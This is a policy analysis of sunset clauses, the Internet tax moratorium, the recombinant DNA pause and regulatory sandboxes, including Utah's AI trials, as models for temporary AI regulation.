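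The mechanism is also unclear. In Tennessee, every new rule expires within a year unless the legislature extends it, yet from 2005 through 2010 the legislature let only one rule lapse. Agencies may write fewer rules when they know that legislators will review them, or states that dislike regulation may be more likely to adopt sunsets. Comparing states at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

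Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, follow states from 1963 to 2021. They compare the change in income per person after a state adopted a sunset law with the change over the same years in comparable states without one. They estimate a gain of $14,000 per person, or 59.8 per cent. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, gives a lower figure of about 27 per cent within ten years and says that excluding states without a good match lowers the average further. Some groups of adopting states show losses.

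Even a 27 per cent gain is hard to believe. It would mean about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year for a decade, more than doubling the usual American rate, from reviews that mostly reorganised boards. Oil is a more likely cause of at least part of the gain. Alaska, Louisiana, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming all adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1979, just before or during a huge rise in oil prices. The estimated gains taper off about five years after adoption, roughly when prices began to fall. Unless the comparison removes the whole effect of the oil boom, the estimate for sunset laws includes some of it.

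The study's best case for expiring rules, as opposed to expiring agencies, is Tennessee. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* reports that income there rose about $3,000 more per person than in a weighted mix of similar states, and dates the state's adoption of the policy to 1991. Sobel and Dove date it to 1982. If they are right, the "before" period includes nine years of the policy. The Cicero Institute, where Quandt is chief economist, attributes the gain to Tennessee's strict expiry rule, but the state's legislature extends almost everything, which makes Tennessee a poor example of a strict rule.

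States also chose whether to adopt sunset laws, and those that did already differed from the rest. Earlier research described by Daniels found that adopters tended to have less professional legislatures, little party conflict and large bureaucracies. Daniels found that states usually slow to adopt new policies adopted sunset laws early. Baugus, Bose and Jacob (2021), in *Get in line*, link the use of sunsets to how much of the year legislators work. Such differences can bias estimates of the laws' effects in either direction. Baugus and Bose suggest that inefficient states may have adopted sunsets and then caught up with the others, in which case a simple comparison would miss a real improvement.

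A fall in spending or in the number of rules doesn't show that the remaining rules are better, since a legislature can also let a useful rule lapse. To find out, someone would have to measure each rule's costs and benefits before and after its renewal. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes periodic reviews of this kind for economically significant federal rules, beginning with a pilot study to test whether the reviews are worthwhile. For an AI reporting duty, the equivalent would be to record, well before the renewal vote, how many dangerous incidents the reports revealed and how much the reporting cost companies.

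### The power to block

The political effect of a sunset is easier to explain than its economic effect, because when lawmakers deadlock, a temporary law expires while a permanent one stays in force. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) traces this argument to the First Congress, which debated whether a law taxing imports should expire. Elbridge Gerry warned that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block the law's repeal, and James Madison's proposal for a sunset passed.

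Whether a law is permanent or temporary matters most when government is divided. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an even and independent chance of favouring a law when its future comes up. A permanent law is repealed only if all three oppose it, so it has a seven in eight chance of surviving. A temporary law is renewed only if all three favour it, which has a one in eight chance of happening. If the same party always controlled all three, both laws would have an even chance of surviving.

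Baugus and Bose think state legislatures value sunsets mainly for the bargaining power they give over agencies. Without a sunset, a part-time legislature that dislikes what an agency is doing can threaten its budget, but the agency usually sits inside a large department that legislators do not want to defund. An expiry date lets them threaten the agency alone. Texas let its dentistry board lapse after the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted with another board. A few such cases can keep the threat believable, which may explain why legislators like sunset reviews even though the reviews close almost no agencies.

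Sunset clauses give power to whoever must approve the renewal, which need not be a legislature. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to put expiry dates on many energy regulations. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) explains that existing rules would expire after one year unless the agency extended them, for up to five years at a time. An administration that disliked a rule could end it by doing nothing. Resources' *If/Then* warns that agencies that follow the order without careful analysis may face legal challenges. If Congress allowed a federal agency to renew a freeze on state AI laws, power would similarly shift from Congress to the president.

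Expiry dates can also make agreement possible. The economists Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper have modelled legislators who know that whatever they pass today will be the starting point for their next negotiation. These legislators may reject a change they all want now because they fear being stuck with it later.

For example, suppose two parties must both agree to any change in the law. After a serious AI incident, both want developers to file monthly safety reports for a year. That year of reports is worth 10 to the party that is usually wary of regulation. In each of the next five years, the duty would be worth −4 to that party, but the other party would block repeal. A permanent duty is therefore worth 10 − 20 = −10 to the wary party, which votes against it. With a one-year sunset, the duty is worth 10 to that party, so it votes in favour and the duty passes. Similarly, the party that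 favours regulation may refuse to suspend a rule in an emergency because it fears the other party will block the rule's return. An automatic end to the suspension can reassure it.

A sunset only wins over the wary party if that party believes the duty will end. If it thinks the other side will extend the duty for the full five years with probability q, perhaps by attaching it to a budget that has to pass, the duty is worth 10 − 20q to it, so it votes no despite the sunset when q is above 50 per cent. A record of routine renewal therefore makes a sunset less useful as a concession.

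### Whether a sunset helps a bill pass

Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, tested whether a sunset improves a bill's chances of passing, using bills from the US Congress that began in 2007. A sponsor may add a sunset because a bill is already in trouble, so comparing bills with and without sunsets would be misleading. They needed a factor that influences the choice of a sunset but is otherwise unconnected to the bill's fate, and they used the number of children the legislator has. They estimated the average effect of a sunset on passage at 60 per cent, and at about 20 per cent for bills that actually included one.

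The 20 per cent figure is more useful than the larger one, which is mostly a projection onto bills whose sponsors chose not to use a sunset. Both estimates depend on the assumption about children. Legislators with large families may also be older, more senior or more religious than others, and any of these could affect how well their bills do.

*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) avoids that problem by using a randomised experiment, but it tested members of the public rather than legislators. It showed 1,639 American adults a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of Medicaid patients. The law had no sunset, an ordinary sunset or one that depended on an evaluation, and its content leaned liberal, conservative or neither. Sunsets did not raise support overall, but they made liberals more willing to support conservative laws and more confident that a future Congress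 would change a law that failed. Conservatives did not become more willing to support liberal laws.

The survey took place in late 2019, and its respondents were ordinary adults, who do not trade votes or face party leaders, so the result may not carry over to legislators. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that a sunset is a neutral way to bring two sides together. If sunsets sometimes win votes, comparing a three-year AI law with an otherwise identical permanent one can be misleading, because the permanent one might never have passed.

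### Renewal as a habit

Gersen finds that Congress renews some expiring laws and lets others lapse. It let a tax break for employer-provided legal services lapse in 1992 and the ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. But it extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. The expiry date gave legislators a chance to use that evidence, but they either ignored it or gave politics more weight.

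Expiring laws also compete for legislators' time. Gersen cites research finding that in 1992 they significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of committee chairs. Members with many laws to renew may well bundle them, as Congress has done with the tax "extenders", temporary tax provisions it has periodically renewed since the late 1970s. *Lasting Legislation* attributes the use of temporary tax provisions partly to budget rules, under which a temporary tax cut appears cheaper than a permanent one. For example, Underhill and Ayres report that the 2017 tax law was projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years, against $2.2 trillion without its sunsets. Watchdogs predicted that Congress would extend the cuts before they expired. In July 2025 Congress made most of the individual tax cuts permanent, in the same budget law from which the Senate had removed the ten-year freeze on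 state AI laws. The ban on state taxes on Internet access was also temporary at first.

A short term can be almost as valuable as a long one if renewal is expected. Gersen compares temporary and permanent laws by adding up their yearly benefits, with later years counting for less. Suppose a company gains the same amount from a law each year, and each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the year before.

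| Term | Value to the company, with a permanent law at 100 |
|---|---|
| Three years, certain to end | 27 |
| Three years, with an 80% chance of each renewal | 65 |
| Ten years, certain to end | 65 |

The three-year law with likely renewals lasts 15 years on average. A lobbyist for a company that benefits from a freeze on AI laws might accept three years instead of ten without giving up much, if renewal is likely. But the company would have to pay for a new campaign for each renewal, which the table doesn't include.

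Critics say those repeated campaigns harm the public because legislators can use each deadline to collect donations. Baugus and Bose expected to find this in the states but found little sign of it. Of 25 states with enough information, only one had both a sunset committee more partisan than its legislature and legislative leaders taking part. This measures only the opportunity to use deadlines this way. Gersen points out that repeated lobbying also has an advantage, because lobbyists who know they will need the same legislators' votes in three years have a reason not to mislead them. That could help a legislature that relies on AI companies for information, but only if it can find out when a claim was false.

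Sunset laws make it harder for firms to plan. In Gersen's analysis, people treat a ten-year law much like a permanent one until its end is near, while opponents of a three-year law may wait for it to expire. Companies may rush to use a temporary tax break before it ends, and put off expensive changes that a temporary duty requires. An evaluation at the end of the term will then overstate how effective a permanent tax break would be and understate how effective a permanent duty would be. Under a three-year AI reporting law, for example, a developer might hire a contractor to fill in forms instead of building a system to detect incidents. Reviewers would see poor reports and might conclude that reporting does not work.

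Gersen nonetheless favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks. The public often overestimates such risks at first, and legislators feel pressure to act. A temporary law lets legislators respond without committing themselves permanently. He expects them to learn the most under these laws when the missing knowledge comes from sources such as scientific research and does not depend on how firms respond to the law. Independent research on what AI systems can do would meet that condition better than data on how companies comply.

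The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes an ordinary sunset from experimental legislation, which applies to a limited group or area for a limited time and ends with an evaluation. Evaluators can then compare people inside the experiment with people outside it. If Congress froze AI laws in half the states, evaluators could compare those states with the rest. If the freeze were nationwide, they could compare it only with the years before and after, and AI itself would have changed over that time.

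## Histories of two temporary freezes: Internet taxes and recombinant DNA

In 1998 Congress barred states for three years from taxing Internet access, and supporters of a freeze on AI laws now cite that ban as a model. Earlier, in 1974, molecular biologists agreed to postpone some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Their pause restrained researchers but left lawmakers free to act. Congress eventually made the tax ban permanent, whereas the rules that followed the biologists' pause became looser as evidence came in.

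### From three years to permanence

The Internet Tax Freedom Act stopped state and local governments from imposing new taxes on Internet access, such as a sales tax on a monthly Internet bill. It also banned "multiple" and "discriminatory" taxes on online commerce. A multiple tax falls on a sale that another state has already taxed, without giving credit for the earlier tax. A discriminatory tax treats online sales worse than other sales, for example by charging more on a book bought online than on the same book in a shop. States could still apply ordinary sales taxes to online purchases. A grandfather clause let states keep any access tax they had enforced before October 1998, and 13 states qualified at first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*.

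Congress meant the temporary ban to hold off new taxes while a commission studied the subject, according to *Internet Access Tax Moratorium* (2006), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The Senate Commerce Committee's report on the bill, *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998), described a temporary ban as necessary "to facilitate the development of a fair and uniform taxing scheme". Congress never enacted such a scheme, but it extended the ban eight times.

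| Year of law | Ban to last until | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1 October 2001 | 3 years |
| 2001 | 1 November 2003 | 2 years |
| 2004 | 1 November 2007 | 4 years |
| 2007 | 1 November 2014 | 7 years |
| 2014 | 11 December 2014 | 40 days |
| 2014 | 1 October 2015 | 10 months |
| 2015 | 11 December 2015 | 10 weeks |
| 2015 | 22 December 2015 | 11 days |
| 2015 | 1 October 2016 | 9 months |
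| 2016 | No end date | Permanent |

As in the AI proposals of 2025 and 2026, states could legislate again when the ban expired unless Congress acted. The ban lapsed twice. Congress passed the first extension in November 2001, after the original term had run out, and the ban expired again on 1 November 2003 (Maguire and Noto 2005, *Internet Taxation*). The 2004 law revived it retroactively and gave temporary protection only to taxes that states had been enforcing before the lapse. A state that had started taxing during the lapse would therefore have gained nothing lasting. The expiry of a freeze gives states little real freedom if they expect Congress to renew it retroactively.

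The exemption for existing taxes shrank over time. The 2007 law withdrew it from states that had repealed their access taxes, so a state could not try dropping its tax and restore it later. By 2016 only seven states still taxed access, and their exemption ended on 30 June 2020. The ban still complicates state tax policy, and the Multistate Tax Commission (2026), which represents state tax agencies, discusses it in a draft paper on how states might tax digital products.

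### What the ban cost and what it achieved

Estimates of the lost revenue vary widely because nobody knows which states would have taxed access without the ban. In 2003 the Congressional Budget Office looked only at states that already taxed it, and estimated that they would lose about $160 million to just over $200 million a year by 2008 if their exemption ended. GAO put that loss at roughly 0.1 per cent of their tax revenue, but called the total effect of the ban unclear.

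The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposed the ban, gives a much larger figure of $6.5 billion a year in its 2014 paper *Congress Should End*. It multiplied about 181 million taxable broadband connections by $480 a year each and by each state's sales tax rates, which average about 7.5 per cent. The figure does not include some $500 million from the seven states that still had access taxes.

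The $6.5 billion estimate assumes that every state with a sales tax would have applied it to Internet access. The Congressional Research Service thinks this unlikely, because several states exempt from the freeze gave up their taxes voluntarily and California imposed its own ban in 1999. Seven of the 13 exempt states still taxed access in 2016. If the same share of the other states had taxed it, the loss would have been about $3.5 billion a year. The actual loss was probably lower, because the 13 states had shown the most interest in taxing access.

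The exemption also lets researchers check whether the ban helped people get online. *Has Internet Access Taxation Affected Internet Use?* (Bruce, Deskins and Fox, 2004) compared states with and without access taxes in 1998, 2000 and 2001 and found no evidence that the taxes affected how many people had Internet access. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a GAO study likewise found no significant effect on whether households subscribed or companies offered broadband. These results are plausible because a 7 per cent tax adds $2.80 to a $40 monthly bill, and only about 6 per cent of people who did not use the Internet in 2013 named its cost as the reason.

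The studies tested ordinary taxes at existing rates, though, and the ban's supporters feared worse taxes. In the 1990s some people had proposed "bit taxes", which would have charged users in proportion to the data they sent. If the ban prevented such taxes in every state, it could have helped adoption a great deal, and a comparison between states would not show the effect. The ban also spared Internet companies from dealing with thousands of tax jurisdictions, which the Congressional Research Service counts as a likely benefit but does not quantify.

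### Why Congress kept renewing

By 2004 some states were taxing broadband delivered over telephone lines but not cable broadband, so when Congress renewed the ban, it amended the definition of Internet access to cover both. It also let states tax telephone calls made over the Internet and ordered GAO to study the ban's effects. The approaching deadline made legislators revisit an outdated definition, which is roughly what advocates of short terms hope for.

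Signs that Congress reconsidered the ban itself are harder to find. GAO presented its findings to Congress in May 2007 in its testimony *Internet Access Tax Moratorium*, and later that year Congress gave the ban its longest extension yet. A small and uncertain cost is a fair reason to renew, but the studies had not found the expected benefit either. By the time Congress removed the end date, estimates of the cost had grown with the Internet.

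A simpler explanation is that Internet providers and their customers gained from the ban, while states bore the cost. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities points out that members of Congress could take credit for protecting consumers from a tax while leaving state officials to deal with the lost revenue. Companies also pressed for a wider ban, telling GAO that it covered the network capacity providers buy from other firms as well as what they sell to households. GAO disagreed, but some states had already accepted the broader reading and planned to stop collecting taxes on that capacity.

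The five short extensions of 2014 and 2015 seem to have come more from bargaining than from reassessment of the freeze. At least four were clauses in government funding laws. Some senators reportedly would support an extension only if Congress also passed a bill letting states collect sales tax from out-of-state online shops. The freeze's expiry dates gave these senators bargaining power, as Gersen's account of temporary laws predicts.

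The ban may also have been popular. The National Taxpayers Union's *Internet Tax Freedom Still Matters Today*, which supports the ban, says that making it permanent met little opposition in 2016, although the coalition behind it is now seriously divided. Congress may therefore have renewed the ban without giving in to lobbyists. Still, either popularity or lobbying would probably have led to renewal whatever the studies had found, and neither involves learning from them.

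### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists began the other freeze themselves. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA at chosen points and join pieces from different species. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the excitement and alarm about this work partly to experiments that two graduate students planned in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. The main fear was that bacteria carrying foreign genes might escape and spread a disease that nobody knew how to treat.

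In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists around the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee set no end date, but asked that the pause last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the recombinant DNA from spreading. It also called for an international conference early the next year.

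About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), they voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the call for the pause but now wanted to end it without such detailed restrictions. The pause had lasted about seven months.

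The conference replaced a ban on some experiments with graded precautions for nearly all of them. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench, while at the highest they worked behind air locks and showered on leaving. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous organisms. The statement described the risk ratings as "interim assignments", which scientists would need to revise up or down with experience.

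The day after the conference, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Formal guidelines followed in June 1976. They were not law and bound only NIH-funded research, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply. NIH could punish violations by withholding grants, as it did after Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, tried an unauthorised gene treatment on two patients in 1980.

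Fredrickson, who was director of NIH in 1976, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were already weakening by that spring. He issued the guidelines before completing the environmental review that the law seemed to require, because he thought waiting would be worse. A voluntary pause may therefore work for some months among people who know one another and depend on the same funders, but it may not be a substitute for rules that last for years.

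### Why the guidelines stuck and then moved

Within six months of the guidelines' publication, Fredrickson thought they clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who wrote them had taken too little advice from experts on infection, who knew that the standard laboratory bacterium, a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, was unlikely to cause an epidemic. K-12 was the host in about 80 per cent of the experiments. NIH's advisory committee began work on a revision in January 1977, and a workshop that June brought together old and new evidence about K-12. The revised guidelines did not take effect until January 1979.

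For those two and a half years the guidelines were, in Fredrickson's words, "practically frozen", even though a standing committee existed, the containment levels made partial changes easy, and the evidence was favourable. The 1976 text promised frequent revision but contained no procedure for it. Fredrickson had avoided formal procedures because he feared they would make the guidelines rigid. Without them, each change could be challenged as a breach of due process, and the revision went through two public hearings, an environmental assessment and a review by the health secretary's staff. The missing procedure was not the only cause of the delay, since opponents also sued NIH twice and Congress was considering its own bills.

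The lack of an expiry date also made the guidelines harder to change, because they stayed in force while officials argued. A sunset clause would have put pressure on defenders of the old rules, but it would have risked leaving no federal standard while several towns were debating their own restrictions.

The version issued in December 1978 contained a procedure. Anyone's proposal had to appear in the government's official journal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee discussed it in public, and the NIH director decided. NIH also added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists. Changes then came quickly, as Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, recounts:

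- In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment required for some experiments with K-12 and let many researchers notify a local committee instead of NIH.
- In November 1980 it lowered the requirements for other host organisms.
- In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12, and with a few other hosts, from the guidelines.
- In April 1982 it simplified the guidelines again but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

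The levels allowed NIH to move one class of experiments down a step without settling whether the technology as a whole was safe. It therefore never faced the all-or-nothing choice that makes delay attractive in Pindyck's model. In 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them binding.

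Researchers could also test the feared harm in small, inexpensive experiments. They could learn whether K-12 passes its genes to other gut bacteria without releasing anything to the public, and two British scientists had brought experimental evidence on this to Asilomar. This was what Gans, writing about AI, calls lab learning. But the rules held back some of that learning. Fredrickson observes that answers would ultimately have to come from the experiments that the scientists had restricted as potentially hazardous. One of the lawsuits, which sought to block a government study of the risks, failed in March 1978.

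LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, estimates in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that all this caution set research back by two or three years at most. He gives no calculation, and he was hardly a neutral judge because he had helped to run the system. A delay of that size would still be serious for AI. In the 30 months that NIH took to revise its first guidelines, METR's time horizon would double between four and seven times at the two rates METR has estimated.

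The table compares the two histories on the five choices that every such rule involves.

| Choice | Internet tax ban | Recombinant DNA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | New state and local taxes on access, and unfair taxes on online commerce | Two types of experiment in 1974, then nearly all such research, graded by risk |
| Length | Three years, later permanent | Seven months for the pause, no end date for the guidelines |
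| Trigger | None | A conference for the pause, and from 1978 any proposal that the committee accepted for discussion |
| Who decides | Congress | Scientists at first, then the NIH director with a committee's advice |
| Default on expiry | States may tax | No expiry, so the guidelines continue |

### The Internet precedent in the AI debate

The tax ban helped inspire the attempt to freeze state AI laws. The R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back* reports that Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, drew on the ban when he suggested an AI moratorium in 2024. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that pausing state AI rules "emulates a proven strategy" that helped unlock the Internet's economic potential. Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* argues more narrowly that AI, like the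 Internet, crosses state lines and that companies cannot comply with fifty different sets of laws.

The Internet flourished under the ban, but that does not prove the ban helped. Bruce and colleagues found no sign that the Internet did worse in the states that kept their taxes. The argument about conflicting laws has more support. The case for a single standard may be stronger for AI than it was for taxes, because a company can calculate what it owes under many tax codes more easily than it can build one product that satisfies many safety rules.

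Critics reply that the two bans cover very different things. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025) argues that the tax law dealt with one well-defined activity and had explicit guidelines and a sunset, while an AI freeze would have covered employment, health care, housing and elections. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* adds that Thierer's original idea seemed to let states require transparency from AI companies, while the 2025 House text expressly covered documentation requirements.

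The sunset is the weakest part of this reply, because the AI freeze of 2025 also had an end date, and the tax ban continued past its own. The point about scope is much better, and the tax ban's history strengthens it. Even "Internet access" needed a new definition within six years, and companies, states and auditors disagreed about which services it covered. The 2025 text had much broader definitions and would probably have led to far more disputes.

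Two other differences between the tax law and the 2025 text matter more for how long a freeze should last. The tax law let states keep taxes they already enforced, but the 2025 text would have suspended existing AI laws along with new ones. A state that cannot tax Internet access also loses money, which it can estimate and partly make up from other taxes, while a freeze on regulating a dangerous use of AI may lead to harm that nobody can undo. Without reporting duties, the state might not find out about that harm. In the formal models, lasting damage makes early action easier to justify.

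The DNA case is another precedent for handling conflicting local rules. Fredrickson considered a "Balkanization" of research one of the most serious threats of the period, and some supporters of federal legislation wanted it to override stricter local standards. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, but none became law. Several states and towns adopted their own rules, but the NIH guidelines still became the common standard because most researchers needed federal money. AI companies don't need that money, so a government copying this approach would have to find other leverage, perhaps its own purchases of AI.

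### What two chosen cases can prove

The tax ban shows that a three-year freeze on state lawmaking can become permanent without evidence that it achieved its purpose, so a short term does not guarantee that Congress will reconsider. This one case does not show how often that happens, and Congress did let another temporary law, the assault weapons ban, lapse. The eight extensions are also not eight separate pieces of evidence, because five of them came within about 15 months as part of one long negotiation.

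The DNA guidelines show that officials can loosen a strict rule within a few years when evidence favours it. The Asilomar statement expected revisions in both directions, but the feared epidemic never came, and all the major revisions up to 1982 relaxed the rules. So nobody learned whether the committee could have tightened them as quickly after bad news, with laboratories and companies already committed to the research. Some critics also doubted that NIH could regulate impartially. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that the biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw an irreconcilable conflict of interest in an agency regulating the research it paid for.

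The design of the rules may explain less of the difference between the two outcomes than it seems to, because in both cases the best-organised group largely got what it wanted. Biologists got the looser guidelines they wanted, which the evidence supported, and internet companies got a longer tax ban although the evidence did not show that it helped. Measuring how much a standing committee and graded rules contribute by themselves would require a case where they led to a decision that such a group opposed. The closest example here is the 1982 vote to keep the guidelines mandatory, but by then the guidelines no longer covered most of the research.

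## Studies of regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox relaxes a rule for one company at a time while everyone else still has to follow it, so a mistake affects few people. NIH, by contrast, relaxed its DNA rules by class of experiment. More than fifty countries have set up sandboxes for financial products, and some governments have opened them for AI. Researchers know more about what sandboxes do for companies than about what regulators learn from them.

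### From application to exit

Utah created an AI sandbox in 2024. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes how a healthcare company joins. The company first submits a proposal of two to ten pages that names the relief it wants. If the office is interested, the company writes a second proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, which the office sends to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience. The office then tries out the product and looks for ways to make it fail. Finally, the two sides negotiate an agreement, which the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign.

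Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) limits a company's first term of regulatory relief to 12 months and allows two 12-month extensions, for a maximum of three years. The company must request an extension at least 30 days before the term ends. If the state's AI policy office refuses, the ordinary rule applies to the company again. The office can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

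The start date of a sandbox term affects how much of the term can produce data. The first prescription pilot in Utah's sandbox, run by the company Doctronic, had a term from October 2025 to October 2026, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The product didn't go live until January, so about a quarter of the term passed before it could produce any data. A newer contract with the company Nolla Health, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), starts the 12-month term on the day customers can use the product.

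The Nolla contract also shows how few rules a sandbox has to suspend. The company gets relief from specified licensing rules but must obey every other law, including any Utah passes during the trial. Physically harmed patients can still sue under any law the contract does not waive. Unlike a freeze, this kind of relief does not stop the legislature from responding to bad news, because new laws override it.

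During the trial, the company sends the office data every month and meets with the office to discuss the data. By the end of the eleventh month, it submits a yearly report, in which it can ask for an extension or a change in the law. The office reports its own findings and recommended legislation to a legislative committee before 30 November each year. Utah also has an older sandbox for businesses in general, whose participants must file a report within 30 days of leaving. According to FindLaw, that report must cover harm to consumers, lawsuits and complaints, among other things.

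A regulator could learn from the trial data whether a rule blocks a product for reasons unrelated to the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Utah, for example, normally requires a licensed professional to renew a prescription. If software renews prescriptions as safely as physicians do, the legislature could replace the licence requirement with a performance standard and use the data to decide where to set it. If the software makes mistakes with certain drugs, the legislature could use the data to decide which exceptions the new rule needs.

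### The British sandbox and the money firms raised

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, pioneered regulatory sandboxes. It admits firms in groups called cohorts. McKee and Troullinou (2022) explain in *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox* that the FCA asks whether a product is "genuinely innovative" and how it would benefit consumers, businesses or markets. Firms have tested a range of products, including blockchain payment services and financial education platforms.

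The strongest quantitative study of any sandbox, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), uses these cohorts to compare firms' fundraising before and after entry. Cohorts entered on different dates, so at any moment some firms were in the sandbox and similar ones were not. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of entry from changes in investment across all financial technology firms. For example, if funding rises by 10 per cent at firms outside the sandbox and by 25 per cent at firms that have just entered, the estimated effect of entry is 15 percentage points.

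After entering a sandbox, firms raised 15 per cent more capital and were 50 per cent more likely to raise any capital at all. They were also more likely to survive, and they patented more.

Comparing early entrants with later ones answers part of the objection that the FCA picks promising firms, because the FCA picked both groups. The comparison accounts less well for timing, since a firm may apply when its product is nearly ready and it would be seeking investors anyway, in which case its funding would have risen without the sandbox. The estimate may also include money that investors moved from a rival outside the sandbox to a firm inside it, which would leave total funding unchanged.

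Entry might attract investors for several reasons. VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* points out that investors know little about new financial products and cannot predict how regulators will treat them. A sandbox may reduce both kinds of uncertainty. Admission may also work as a seal of approval. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), who studied the same sandbox, quote a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which firms said that acceptance had raised their credibility with investors and customers, although the FCA insists that it does not pick winners. If admission does work as a seal of approval, part of the 15 per cent reflects the decision to admit a firm and would appear even if the regulator learned nothing from the trial.

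The study did not measure whether consumers were harmed or whether the FCA wrote better rules afterwards, so a sandbox that helped a harmful product find investors would look like a success. The results give a government that wants more start-ups a good reason to open a sandbox, but they do not help it decide how long to suspend a rule or whether to repeal it.

### Complaints about legal services in Utah

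An evaluation of a legal services sandbox comes closer to measuring harm. The Utah Supreme Court opened the sandbox in 2020 to let non-lawyer advocates and firms with non-lawyer owners offer legal help, under supervision that depends on the risk. *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, by IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, reports that participants had provided more than 76,000 services by January 2024. Those services led to 14 complaints. Nine involved a harm as the programme defines it, or about one for every 8,400 services. Three audits of service quality found no material or substantial harm.

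Clients can complain only about harm that they notice. Someone who loses a claim because of poor advice may never find out that better advice would have won it. If only one harmed client in twenty complained, the nine cases would represent 180 cases of harm, or one in about 420 services. The sandbox's rate also needs to be compared with the rate for ordinary lawyers doing the same work. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether relaxing the rules made clients safer or less safe.

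During the trial, the share of delivery models that involved lawyers also rose from 72 to 79 per cent, and work shifted away from family law and end-of-life planning towards military and immigration matters. The complaint figures are therefore weaker evidence about legal help from non-lawyers than the sandbox's purpose would suggest. IAALS adds that high entry costs and complexity may limit the programme's wider impact.

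The court had planned a two-year pilot but extended it to seven years. It later narrowed entry, favouring applicants who would serve people with little access to legal help. The court did not consider a low complaint rate enough reason to open the market further.

### Utah's AI trials

Utah has signed AI agreements with at least seven companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* describes the first, from December 2024, which covers a mental wellness app for teenagers. If the app's conversations become ones that legally require a therapist's licence, the company has 30 days to fix the problem. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports on another trial, in which dental hygienists use AI to make some diagnoses without a dentist.

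The Doctronic pilot has produced the most public information. Its software asks patients about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. It is not allowed to handle controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample.

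A group of medicines can leave the pilot's first phase only after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval, regardless of the dates in the contract. Without that evidence, the restriction stays in place, as in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues. In the newer trials that cover first prescriptions or treatment plans, physicians must also go back to reviewing every case after a severe adverse event, which must be reported to regulators within 24 hours.

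After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found possible weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that by October, reviewing physicians had agreed with the software in 91 per cent of cases, or 97 per cent after a second review.

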